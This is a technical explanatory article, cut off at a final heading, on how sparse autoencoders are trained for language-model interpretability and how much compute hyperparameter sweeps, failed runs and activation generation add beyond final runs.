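# The cost of hyperparameter sweeps and failed runs in training sparse autoencoders

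## What is a sparse autoencoder, and which settings must be chosen before training one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. The SAE rewrites this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers can then study each direction to try to work out what it represents. They must choose several settings before training an SAE. A poor choice can make a run unusable, so a project may train more SAEs than it keeps.

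### Why researchers decompose activations

Single neurons, which are the individual entries of the vector, are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher learns very little from knowing that this neuron is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same problem.

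A suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, such as being written in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks with artificial data. It occurred when each feature was present only rarely, and it caused some interference between features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with colours. If red is (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1), then purple is (1, 1), so three colours share two numbers, and both numbers are needed to identify purple.

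The rarity of features might also make it possible to recover them. If only a few are present on any one token, the activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions, and a method that looks for sums of few directions might find them. Nobody can check the result against a list of the true features because, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the features of a trained network are usually unknown and researchers have to estimate them. For this reason, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use "latent" for a direction that an SAE has learned and "feature" for whatever the language model represents.

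### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by that number and adds up the results:

f = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants (biases), and the columns of D are the latents' directions. The activation function σ sets many of the entries of f to zero, and a latent is active on a token when its entry is above zero. The output x̂ is the reconstruction. The SAE's width, n, is the number of latents, and it is usually much larger than the length of x. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

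Training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Take x = (4.3, 1.6) and an SAE with four latents, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Let b be zero. Suppose the encoder gives latent 1 the value 3, latent 3 the value 2, and the other two zero. The decoder then computes

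3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6).

The reconstruction is off by 0.1 in one coordinate, so the loss is 0.01. Two latents are active on this token. L0, the standard measure of sparsity, is the average number of active latents per token, taken over many tokens. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

### Three ways to keep the number of active latents low

Reconstruction loss alone gives no reason to use few latents. Something else has to enforce sparsity, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the common designs as cases of one general loss:

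loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f) + αL_aux

S is a penalty that grows as f becomes less sparse, and λ is its weight. L_aux is an optional auxiliary loss that gives unused latents a gradient so that they become useful again, and α is its weight. The designs differ mainly in σ and S. To compare them, suppose the encoder in the example computes values of 3, 0.2, 2 and −0.5 for the four latents before applying σ.

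**L1 penalty.** The original design, which Bricken and colleagues used, takes σ to be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalises the sum of the activations:

S(f) = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

ReLU removes only the −0.5, so three latents stay active and the penalty is 5.2λ. Training can lower the penalty by pushing the stray 0.2 to zero, as intended, but also by shrinking the useful latents. With only latents 1 and 3 active, cutting latent 1 from 3 to 2.9 raises the reconstruction loss from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowers the penalty by 0.1λ. If λ is above 0.3, the total loss falls even though the reconstruction is worse. The L1 coefficient λ also controls L0 only indirectly, so a researcher picks λ, trains, and then measures the resulting L0.

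**TopK.** Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and put the limit into the activation function:

σ = keep the k largest values, set the rest to zero

With k = 2, the example keeps the values 3 and 2. The researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used k = 64 in an SAE with 2.1 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The later variant BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more than a simple one.

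**JumpReLU.** Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold θ and penalised the count of active latents directly:

σ(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0; S(f) = number of active latents

A threshold of 0.5 removes the stray 0.2 and leaves the 3 and the 2 at full size. The penalty is 2λ regardless of the size of those two values, so it does not push them to shrink. However, a count has no useful gradient with respect to a threshold, so training uses a substitute, the straight-through estimator (STE), which gives a gradient only inside a window of width ε, the bandwidth, around the threshold.

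All three designs are still used. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for the open-source training library SAELens, labels L1 and TopK SAEs "legacy" and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU, but warns that JumpReLU may be trickier to train. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU for the Qwen3 models.

### The settings, and the words for trying them out

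Training finds the matrices, the biases and the JumpReLU thresholds. A hyperparameter is a value that a person must choose before training, such as n, k or λ. Every design needs a width, a learning rate (the size of each adjustment), a batch size (the number of tokens used for each adjustment) and a token budget (the number of tokens in the run). *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes a modest run of 30,000 adjustments with 4,096 tokens each, about 123 million tokens in total, which took about three hours on one H100 chip.

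A sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in one or more settings. Researchers also repeat runs, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting values of E and D. The spread in results between seeds shows how much of a difference between two SAEs may be due to chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five seeds at each L0 they tested. Their runs used synthetic data and took 15 to 20 minutes each, so five repeats were practical. At three hours a run, five repeats would take fifteen hours per setting.

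Dead latents are a common problem in training runs. A dead latent is one that has not fired for a long stretch of training, and it takes up memory and compute without contributing to any reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. Papers define "long" differently, so two that both report 5% dead latents may not be measuring the same thing. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, while Bricken and colleagues waited for 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or roughly 102 million vectors, before they reset a latent.

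To compare designs, researchers train SAEs at several levels of sparsity and plot the reconstruction error of each against its L0. The curve of the lowest error reached at each L0 is called the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. Some researchers measure the error as squared distance, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues mainly measure how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. A better frontier does not guarantee a better SAE. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible vector perfectly by giving each its own latent, yet be of no interest.

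The table lists what each design asks for, with values from published recipes.

| Design | Setting | What it controls | Published values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Width n | Number of latents | 16,384 to about 1 million in Lieberum and colleagues |
| All | Learning rate | Size of each adjustment | 0.00007 in Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
| All | Batch size | Tokens per adjustment | 4,096 in Rajamanoharan and colleagues; 131,072 in most runs of Gao and colleagues |
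| All | Token budget | Length of the run | 123 million in *Multilingual Steering by Design*; 4 to 16 billion in Lieberum and colleagues |
| L1 | L1 coefficient λ | Weight of the penalty | 0.0017 to 0.017 in Gao and colleagues; 5 in Decode Research's sample run |
| L1 | Warm-up of λ | Steps over which λ rises from zero | First 5% of training in Decode Research's sample run |
| TopK | k | Active latents per token | 64 in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* |
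| TopK | Auxiliary latents | Dead latents that take part in the auxiliary loss | 512 in Gao and colleagues |
| TopK | Auxiliary weight α | Strength of the auxiliary loss | 1/32 in Gao and colleagues |
| TopK | Dead-latent limit | Tokens without firing before a latent counts as dead | 10 million in Gao and colleagues |
| JumpReLU | Initial threshold | Starting value of θ | 0.001 in Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
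| JumpReLU | Bandwidth ε | Width of the window that gives a gradient | 0.001 in Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
| JumpReLU | Penalty weight λ | Cost of each active latent | Several values per site in Lieberum and colleagues, with a warm-up over 10,000 steps |

These lists give only the minimum settings. Anthropic's JumpReLU variant, which Decode Research documents and describes as a bit easier to train, adds a scale for a smoother penalty and a weight for one more loss term.

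The two entries for the L1 coefficient differ by a factor of several hundred or more, but they are not comparable because λ depends on the units of the activations. Doubling every activation quadruples the squared error, doubles the L1 penalty and leaves the number of active latents unchanged. To keep the same balance, a researcher would have to double λ in an L1 design and quadruple it in a JumpReLU design, where the threshold and bandwidth would also have to double. Only k could stay the same. Lieberum and colleagues found that the sizes of raw activations can differ by orders of magnitude between parts of a single model, so they rescaled all activations to a common size before training. This lets the same value of λ or ε work more reliably across layers.

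### Two reasons to run a sweep

A researcher who wants one good SAE sometimes has to train several, because the best setting isn't known in advance. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in language models, tried L1 coefficients of 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.005 and kept 0.001. The compute spent on the three rejected values is search cost. Final-run cost is the compute spent on the SAE that is kept, and failure cost is the compute spent on runs that broke. If each run took three hours, a sweep over four values would take twelve hours, nine of which would be search cost.

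In other cases the researcher wants all the SAEs, because no single L0 suits every purpose. Lowering L0 leaves fewer latents to read for each token but makes the reconstruction less faithful. *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, contains more than 2,000 SAEs, or more than 400 if those that differ only in sparsity are counted as one. Lieberum and colleagues swept λ to produce this range of sparsity levels. They swept the bandwidth ε to find a single good value, since nobody needs a range of SAEs with worse bandwidths. After testing ε at several layers and sites, they settled on 0.001 and used it for every SAE in the collection.

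TopK lets a researcher set k directly instead of searching for the λ that gives the desired L0, but testing six levels of sparsity still takes six runs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared designs on the small model Pythia 70M, using six values of k for TopK, from 8 to 256, and five values of λ for the L1 design.

One grid can also both trace the frontier and tune the learning rate. For their L1 baseline, Gao and colleagues swept five values of λ to trace the frontier and four learning rates to find the best one at each point, which makes twenty combinations if every pair gets a run. The L1 runs still did not match chosen values of L0. To compare the designs at an L0 of exactly 128, Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between runs for every design except TopK.

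## What do efficiency claims count, and what do they leave out?

A researcher who calls an SAE design efficient may mean that it reaches a lower error with the same compute, that its arithmetic runs faster, that an added part brings little overhead, or that it is easier to tune. Only the last of these concerns how much hyperparameter search the design needs, and it is the hardest to quantify.

### Four kinds of claim

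Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4's activations and plotted the lowest error they reached against the compute of each run. The error fell roughly along a power law. They warn that the comparison across widths is not quite fair, since a low error is easier to reach with more latents to choose from. The plot also includes only the compute of the runs shown, and leaves out the sweeps of small SAEs that they extrapolated from to set learning rates for large ones. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, also focus on the run itself, and propose a new design to reduce the compute that very wide SAEs need.

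Claims about speed often concern kernels, the low-level routines that carry out single operations on a chip. Each training step of an SAE takes six large matrix products. Two produce the reconstruction, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, and the other four compute the gradients of the two matrices, the latents and the input bias. In a TopK SAE nearly all the latents are zero on any given token, so most of the multiplications in five of these products are wasted. Gao and colleagues wrote kernels that skip them. The encoder still has to compute a value for every latent to find the k largest. Since one of the six products must still be computed in full, the theoretical speed-up is up to 6 times. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use a variant of these kernels in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, for networks that cover several layers at once. In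 these networks, the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers if every multiplication is done, but only roughly in proportion to the number of layers if the zeros are skipped.

An overhead claim is narrower still. Gao and colleagues estimate that their auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to training compute, since it can reuse values the encoder has already computed. That figure is relative to training one SAE and excludes any runs used to choose the auxiliary loss's settings.

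Gao and colleagues also say TopK makes tuning simpler. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), who trained the *Llama Scope* suite of 256 TopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, likewise call a preset L0 more intuitive. Neither group estimates how many runs this saves. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives some idea of the difference in practice. The researchers set k to each of six target values for the TopK designs, but they needed grids of six penalties for the L1 designs, and the grid for one design (0.012 to 0.060) did not carry over to another (0.012 to 0.080).

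A claim about a single run can also leave out part of that run. The blog post *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in Less Than 30 Minutes* reports a training time of 26 minutes, compared with a more typical three to four hours, but excludes the time the language model took to generate the activations. For a narrow SAE, generating activations may take most of the computation.

### An accounting formula

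Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, start from an older rule of thumb for the cost of a machine-learning result R:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of examples, and H is the number of experiments. The paper notes that researchers commonly report E × D and mostly leave out H.

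For an SAE, E has two parts. The language model has to process each token to produce an activation vector, which takes g operations, and the SAE then has to learn from that vector, which takes s operations. A run on D tokens therefore costs

C = D × (g + s).

A project makes many runs. If each one generates its own activations, the total is

C = sum of Dᵢ × (g + sᵢ) over all final, search, failed and repeated runs.

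This sum overstates the cost of a well-organised project, though, because the activations don't depend on the SAE. Two SAEs with different values of k can learn from the same vectors, so the language model needs to run only once for both. If G is the cost of all the activations that the project really generated, the total becomes

C = G + sum of Dᵢ × sᵢ over the same runs.

For m SAEs of equal size that share one pass through the data, the cost relative to a single SAE is

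(g + m × s) / (g + s).

If g is much larger than s, this stays close to 1 even for a fairly large sweep. If s is much larger than g, it comes close to m, and sharing hardly helps.

The formula leaves out evaluation, which can be the largest item. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) puts the training of its language-model SAEs at about 84 hours on an H100, and their evaluation, repeated at many points during training, at 500 to 650 hours. Few projects need to evaluate their SAEs that often, but a sweep is useful only once its results are measured, so even a modest one needs some compute for evaluation on every run.

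### Six SAEs for about a dollar

It is realistic to train six SAEs at different sparsity levels. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, targets six values of L0, from 20 to 640, for each combination of layer, width and design, and trains all the SAEs on the same data in the same order. Karvonen, one of its authors, describes a smaller job in *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*. Training six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on 200 million tokens from the model Gemma-2-2B, including generating the activations, takes about six hours on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and costs about $1.20 in rented time.

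This figure can be checked by counting operations. Suppose the SAEs read layer 12 of the model's 26 layers, counting from zero. The model then has to run 13 layers, which hold about 1 billion parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes about 2 billion operations and 200 million tokens take about 4 × 10¹⁷.

The activation vector has 2,304 entries, so the encoder and decoder matrices each have 16,384 × 2,304 entries, or about 38 million. Six matrix products, with two operations per entry, require about 450 million operations per token. The whole run requires 0.9 × 10¹⁷ operations for each SAE.

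Training one SAE on its own therefore takes 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, more than 80% of them in the language model. Training six SAEs that share the activations takes (4 + 6 × 0.9) × 10¹⁷ = 9.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 1.9 times as many. To finish in six hours, the card has to perform about 44 trillion operations per second, roughly 60% of its peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic. That is high but possible, so the price is plausible. Training the six SAEs separately would cost about $3.75 at this rate.

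The result depends heavily on width. The table shows the same calculation for SAEs with 1,048,576 latents, 64 times as many as before, on the same tokens. Compute is given in units of 10¹⁷ operations.

| Width | One SAE | Six SAEs, separate activations | Six SAEs, shared activations | Shared cost relative to one SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4.9 | 29.4 | 9.4 | 1.9 times |
| 1,048,576 | 62 | 372 | 352 | 5.7 times |

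By the same numbers, faster kernels and added overhead change the total for the wide SAE much more than for the narrow one. If sparse kernels cut the compute for training the narrow SAE by a factor of six, the whole run would fall from 4.9 to about 4.15, a saving of 15%. For the wide SAE, the run would fall from 62 to about 14, a reduction by a factor of 4.5. An auxiliary loss that adds 10% to SAE training adds less than 2% to the narrow run and about 9% to the wide one. Most published SAEs have widths between these two, so these figures are rough bounds.

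### When runs cannot share activations

Sharing one pass works only if the researcher knows all the settings at the start. In a sequential search, the second value of λ depends on the result of the first, and by then the activations are gone unless the researcher stored them. Six sequential runs, each with fresh activations, take the full 29.4 in the narrow case. If one of six SAEs fails, the wasted training is only 0.9, but rerunning it alone takes 4.9 because it also needs fresh activations.

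Storing the activations can solve this. In the six-SAE example they would take about 1.8 terabytes at 32-bit precision, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. At the scale of *Gemma Scope*, storage is a serious engineering problem. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens at a single site of Gemma 2 9B, and about 20 pebibytes in all. They still found it worthwhile because, by their estimate, keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them once more. It also let them sweep the sparsity penalty separately from other settings and retrain SAEs whenever they wanted. They add that generating activations on the fly would be better if disk space were short, the disks were too slow, or the exact settings were known in advance.

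Disk speed matters because an SAE is a shallow network that gets through its data very quickly. To train one SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data, Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than a gibibyte per second. Training several SAEs with separate readers would have multiplied that rate, so they set up servers that each held a buffer of batches for many training jobs. A job that crashed or fell behind could request the batches it had missed. With this setup, different SAEs were no longer trained on exactly the same data in the same order, which makes comparisons between them slightly less controlled.

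Memory is another limit. An SAE with 1,048,576 latents on Gemma-2-2B has about 4.8 billion parameters. Standard training stores four 32-bit numbers for each one (the parameter, its gradient and two running averages), or about 77 gigabytes, so an H100 with 80 gigabytes has no room for a second SAE. Lower precision helps somewhat. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire) tried eleven precision recipes on one layer of each of two small models and fitted an SAE of this width on a single GPU, as long as the running averages were kept out of low precision. Training six such SAEs would still take six GPUs or six consecutive runs, and the table shows that sharing would save little more in either case.

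Some searches change the activations. A researcher who wants to compare training texts or context lengths has to run the language model again for each option, because activations stored for one option can't be reused for another. Comparing layers is less of a problem, since a single pass produces the activations of every layer.

### What language-model developers have measured

Machine-learning researchers have measured development costs for whole language models more carefully than for SAEs. In an early example, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum went through the logs of every training job behind one of their own language-processing models. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, or $52 to $175 of cloud time. Tuning it for a new dataset took an estimated 24 jobs and cost $1,238 to $4,205. The full project ran for 172 days,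 with 123 small grid searches and 4,789 jobs in total, and cost $103,000 to $350,000. The shortest jobs lasted three minutes, a sign that they had crashed. The project used about 2,000 times as many GPU-hours as training the model once.

*The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) gave two prices for each language model, one for a single run and a "fully-loaded" one for two configurations with ten runs each. The resulting multiplier of 20 is assumed rather than measured, and the review calls it a somewhat modest upper bound.

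Morrison, Na and colleagues measured the resources used to develop OLMo, a series of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Before and between the final training runs, the developers made 813 other runs to stabilise training and to choose settings and data. These development runs used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and the final runs used 913, so development took a third of the total. It took a larger share of the GPU-hours, 41% (680,000 out of 1.65 million).

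Development took up a much larger share of the total for the later Olmo 3 models. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million GPU-hours, 5.6 times what the final runs used. Development, including hyperparameter searches and failed runs, accounted for 6.85 million of those hours (82.2%). In the earlier work, development used about 50% as much energy as final training, which is a smaller share of the total. They seem to confuse the two ratios when they give the earlier share as about 50%, so the real increase is steeper than the one they report. They also cite an estimate by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu, based on financial disclosures, that final runs make up only 10 to 23% of research compute spending at three large AI companies.

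The breakdown by stage is probably the most useful part for thinking about SAEs. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, where the final run is enormous, and more than 91% at each stage of post-training, where final runs are small and the developers tried many candidates. An SAE is also small compared with the model it is trained on, and when a run costs twenty cents, it is easy to do many. But Olmo 3 went through at least six stages that each needed their own experiments, while an SAE usually has one. It would be a mistake to apply the 82% figure to SAEs, but there is good reason to expect that counting only final runs understates the total compute.

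### What SAE papers disclose

SAE papers from 2025 and 2026 vary in how much compute they report, from an estimate for the whole project to no total at all. Some report compute only for the SAEs they kept. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100-hours for one SAE and 352 for another, but gives no figure for any hyperparameter search. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* gives training times for 90 SAEs, 114 hours in total on two A800 chips. The 90 SAEs cover five designs at six sparsity levels on each of three models, so the total excludes any rejected runs, and readers can't tell whether there were any.

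*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) discloses more about what its compute figure omits. It deals mainly with transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. It puts the budget for the published experiments at 1,000 to 1,200 hours on H200 chips and states that this excludes exploratory runs that produced no reported numbers. The researchers searched for the learning rates by hand, so at least part of the compute for that search was probably used in the excluded runs.

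Only *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* estimates the compute for its full project, at two to three times that of the reported experiments. The additional runs included ablations, batch-size sweeps and other L0 schedules, which the paper omits because the results did not change its findings. Outside SAE research, *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (2026), a study of recordings from brain cells, used run logs to estimate its total at about 15,000 GPU-hours, 1.6 times the 9,500 for its reported experiments. Neither ratio is directly comparable with the 5.6 for Olmo 3, because the reported experiments in both papers already include sweeps and comparisons that Morrison, Smith and Strubell would count as development.

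The published compute totals for *Gemma Scope*, a large public release, don't separate the released SAEs from the bandwidth sweeps that came before them. Lieberum and colleagues state that the release took over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, and Google DeepMind's announcement (2024) gives about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The two figures agree fairly well, at roughly 6 or 7 × 10²² operations. The paper also gives enough detail to estimate the length of a single run. An SAE with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight TPUv3 chips, so 8 billion tokens took about a day.

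In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues list the bandwidth, learning rate, batch size and warm-up, and describe suites of this kind as costly, but the main text does not give even the total compute. A reader can copy the settings without learning how much compute it took to find them. Some of the settings may not have needed a new search, since the bandwidth and learning rate are the same as in the first *Gemma Scope*. It is unclear whether anyone tested other values on the new models first.

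The checklist for papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, already tells authors to disclose whether the full project needed more compute than the reported experiments, and gives preliminary and failed experiments as examples. But authors can fairly answer "Yes" to this item without disclosing that, because its main question is only whether the paper gives enough information to reproduce the experiments. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) answers "Yes" and reports 1,872 GPU-hours for training and 50,595 CPU-hours for generating data, but its answer doesn't mention preliminary or failed runs.

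Search time is easier to report if it is budgeted beforehand. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which has AI coding agents look for better SAE designs, allows one hour to test each idea and three hours for a final evaluation with more seeds and tokens. Both limits include generating the activations, training the baselines and scoring the results. If each of the roughly twenty planned ideas used its full hour and one went on to the final evaluation, the search would take about twenty hours and the final evaluation up to three.

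## What does it cost to tune an L1 penalty?

Because λ controls L0 only indirectly, a researcher who wants a particular L0 may have to train several SAEs before finding the right λ. The number of runs depends on how well a λ chosen for one layer works for others, and on how many other settings need tuning at the same time.

### How λ acts on a single latent

Take one latent whose direction has length 1, and hold everything else in the SAE fixed. Let a be the value that would give the best reconstruction, and f the value the latent takes. Apart from a constant, the loss is

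(a − f)² + λf,

and it is lowest at

f = a − λ/2 if a is above λ/2, and f = 0 otherwise.

λ switches off every latent whose best value is below λ/2, as intended, but it also subtracts λ/2 from every latent that stays on. This subtraction is called shrinkage. The table applies the formula to three latents with perpendicular directions and best values of 3, 1 and 0.2.

| λ | Values under the penalty | Active latents | Squared error | Squared error without shrinkage |
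|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75, 0.75, 0 | 2 | 0.165 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 2.2 | 1.9, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.04 |

Doubling the L1 coefficient λ from 0.5 to 1 leaves the number of active latents unchanged but more than triples the error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that shrinking the activations can lower the loss even when the right latents are already known.

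In real SAEs, a larger λ leaves fewer latents active but also shrinks reconstructions more. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), measured shrinkage with a number γ, which is 1 when reconstructions are the right size and below 1 when they are too small. At one attention site in Google's Gemma-7B, a λ of 0.00009 gave an L0 of 11 and a γ of 0.715. Lowering λ to 0.00001 raised L0 to 330 and γ to 0.895. Their Gated SAE computes which latents are active separately from how strong they are, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first computation.

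Correcting the latents' values after training helps only a little. Gao and colleagues kept each SAE's choice of active latents and re-optimised their values. The values rose on average in L1 SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, as shrinkage would predict, yet the correction closed only part of the gap between the two designs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a similar result when they froze an L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. The penalty probably also leads the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling can't repair.

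### Why the same λ gives different values of L0

By the formula above, L0 is the average number of latents whose best value exceeds λ/2. Predicting it requires knowing the distribution of those values, which depends on directions the SAE hasn't learned yet. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the relation between λ and L0 as nonlinear and model-dependent, which is why they wrote a controller that adjusts λ during training.

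The cutoff λ/2 is in the same units as the activations, so λ has to grow in proportion to them. The blog post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs trained on all layers of GPT-2 small at once with a shared λ. Both the SAEs' L0 and the size of the activations differed vastly between layers.

Width has a less obvious effect on L0, because a wide SAE can lose most of its latents. At layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with 49,152 latents and a λ of 0.00001, and its L0 was 95. Another SAE had an L0 of only 49, despite having four times as many latents and a slightly weaker penalty, and only about 1% of its latents were still alive. Dead latents can even reverse the effect of λ. At layer 6 of Gemma-7B, raising λ from 0.00001 to 0.00002 lowered L0 from 19 to 10.5, but raising it to 0.00003 brought L0 back up to 18. More than 80% of the latents were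 dead in all three runs.

The sparsity that a given λ produces also depends on learning rate and training length. At one site in Gemma-7B, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00075 raised L0 from 45 to 81 with λ unchanged. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a collection of informal research notes, mentions cases where training twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. Short trial runs are therefore an imperfect guide to λ. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators that compares L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, used pilot runs to aim for a common range of sparsity, but sparsity still varied after full training.

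### The other settings that came with L1 training

In late 2023, Arthur Conmy ranked the parts of the training recipe by importance in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a blog post about a one-layer language model. Width came first, followed by resampling, learning rate warm-up, the learning rate itself and data shuffling. Lower learning rates seemed to raise L0 without improving reconstruction, though Conmy had stopped those runs early and was unsure of the result.

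Resampling means giving dead latents new starting values partway through training. It requires further choices about when and how often to resample, and how to treat the learning rate afterwards. Conmy resampled after 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, and each time cut the learning rate to a tenth and raised it again over 1,000 steps. L0 jumped after each resampling and then settled slightly above its old level, so a measurement taken before it settles is misleading. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a similar scheme and concluded that resampling makes hyperparameter sweeps difficult.

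The L1 penalty also needs a rule for the length of the decoder's directions. Suppose a latent has the value 3 and the direction (1, 0). A value of 0.3 with the direction (10, 0) gives the same reconstruction at a tenth of the penalty, so without a rule, training could keep shrinking the penalty without making the latents any sparser. One solution is to reset every direction to length 1 after each training step. The other, which Anthropic adopted in its April 2024 update, is to multiply each activation by the length of its direction inside the penalty, which makes the penalty 3λ in both cases above. Anthropic believed this was the most important change it had made since *Towards Monosemanticity*. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, and Gao and colleagues found the rule optional for them, though it still reduced the error slightly.

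In the same update, Anthropic dropped resampling and instead raised λ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training. Fewer than 1% of the latents were dead at the end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had no trouble with dead latents in their L1 SAEs as long as they warmed up λ, which they did over the first third of training. With a warm-up, the only setting to choose is its length, rather than the timing and number of resamplings. Anthropic noted that it had not tested every decision in the recipe separately, so some parts may be unnecessary.

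### Can one λ serve several layers?

Anthropic also multiplied each dataset by a constant so that the average length of an activation vector equalled the square root of its number of entries. This was meant to make a given λ mean the same thing across language models of different sizes, and the update suggests λ = 5 as a reasonable default. The table shows the L0 it lists for SAEs at three sites in small models, all with 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps.

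| Site | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 100 | 39 | 20 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264 | 70 | 26 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 82 | 33 | 9 |

(The MLP is one of the blocks inside a layer, and the residual stream is the running total to which each block adds its output.)

With the default λ of 5, L0 still varies by a factor of two across the three sites. Getting an L0 of 50 at every site would require a λ between 2 and 5 at two of them and between 5 and 10 at the third. Rescaling gives the vectors the same average length at each site, but one site can still need more latents than another.

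Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided only the reconstruction loss by the average squared length of the activations, hoping that settings would transfer better. This makes the reconstruction term independent of the activations' scale, but the penalty still doubles when the activations double. In their Gemma-7B runs with the same λ, learning rate and width, L0 ranged from 57 at one site to 610 at another, although dead latents probably account for some of the difference.

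Rescaling the data can save much of the work of tuning λ, as a small project shows. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained SAEs on the changes that fine-tuning makes to the activations of Gemma-2-9B, aiming for an L0 of 20 to 50. The average length of these changes grew about 18-fold between layer 5 and layer 38, so λ would have had to grow by a similar factor if the data were not rescaled. On the raw data from layer 5, a λ of 0.0002 gave an L0 of 7,941, 0.1 gave 2,957, 5 gave 14.5 and 10 gave 7.5. After Prasanth K divided the data by their average length, a λ of 0.08 gave an L0 of 43, 0.12 gave 53 and 0.15 gave 31.

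These numbers fit the scaling rule. The average length at this layer was about 18, so a λ of 0.15 on the rescaled data corresponds to about 2.7 on the raw data, which is between the values that made the SAE too dense and too sparse. However, L0 did not always fall as λ rose, since 0.12 gave a higher L0 than 0.08. Prasanth K then used 0.15 for all 24 SAEs in the study. Each of the seven trial runs made three passes through the data, and each final run made ten. If every pass was the same size, the listed search took about 9% as much training as the final SAEs (21 passes against 240).

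### The baseline grids of Gao and colleagues

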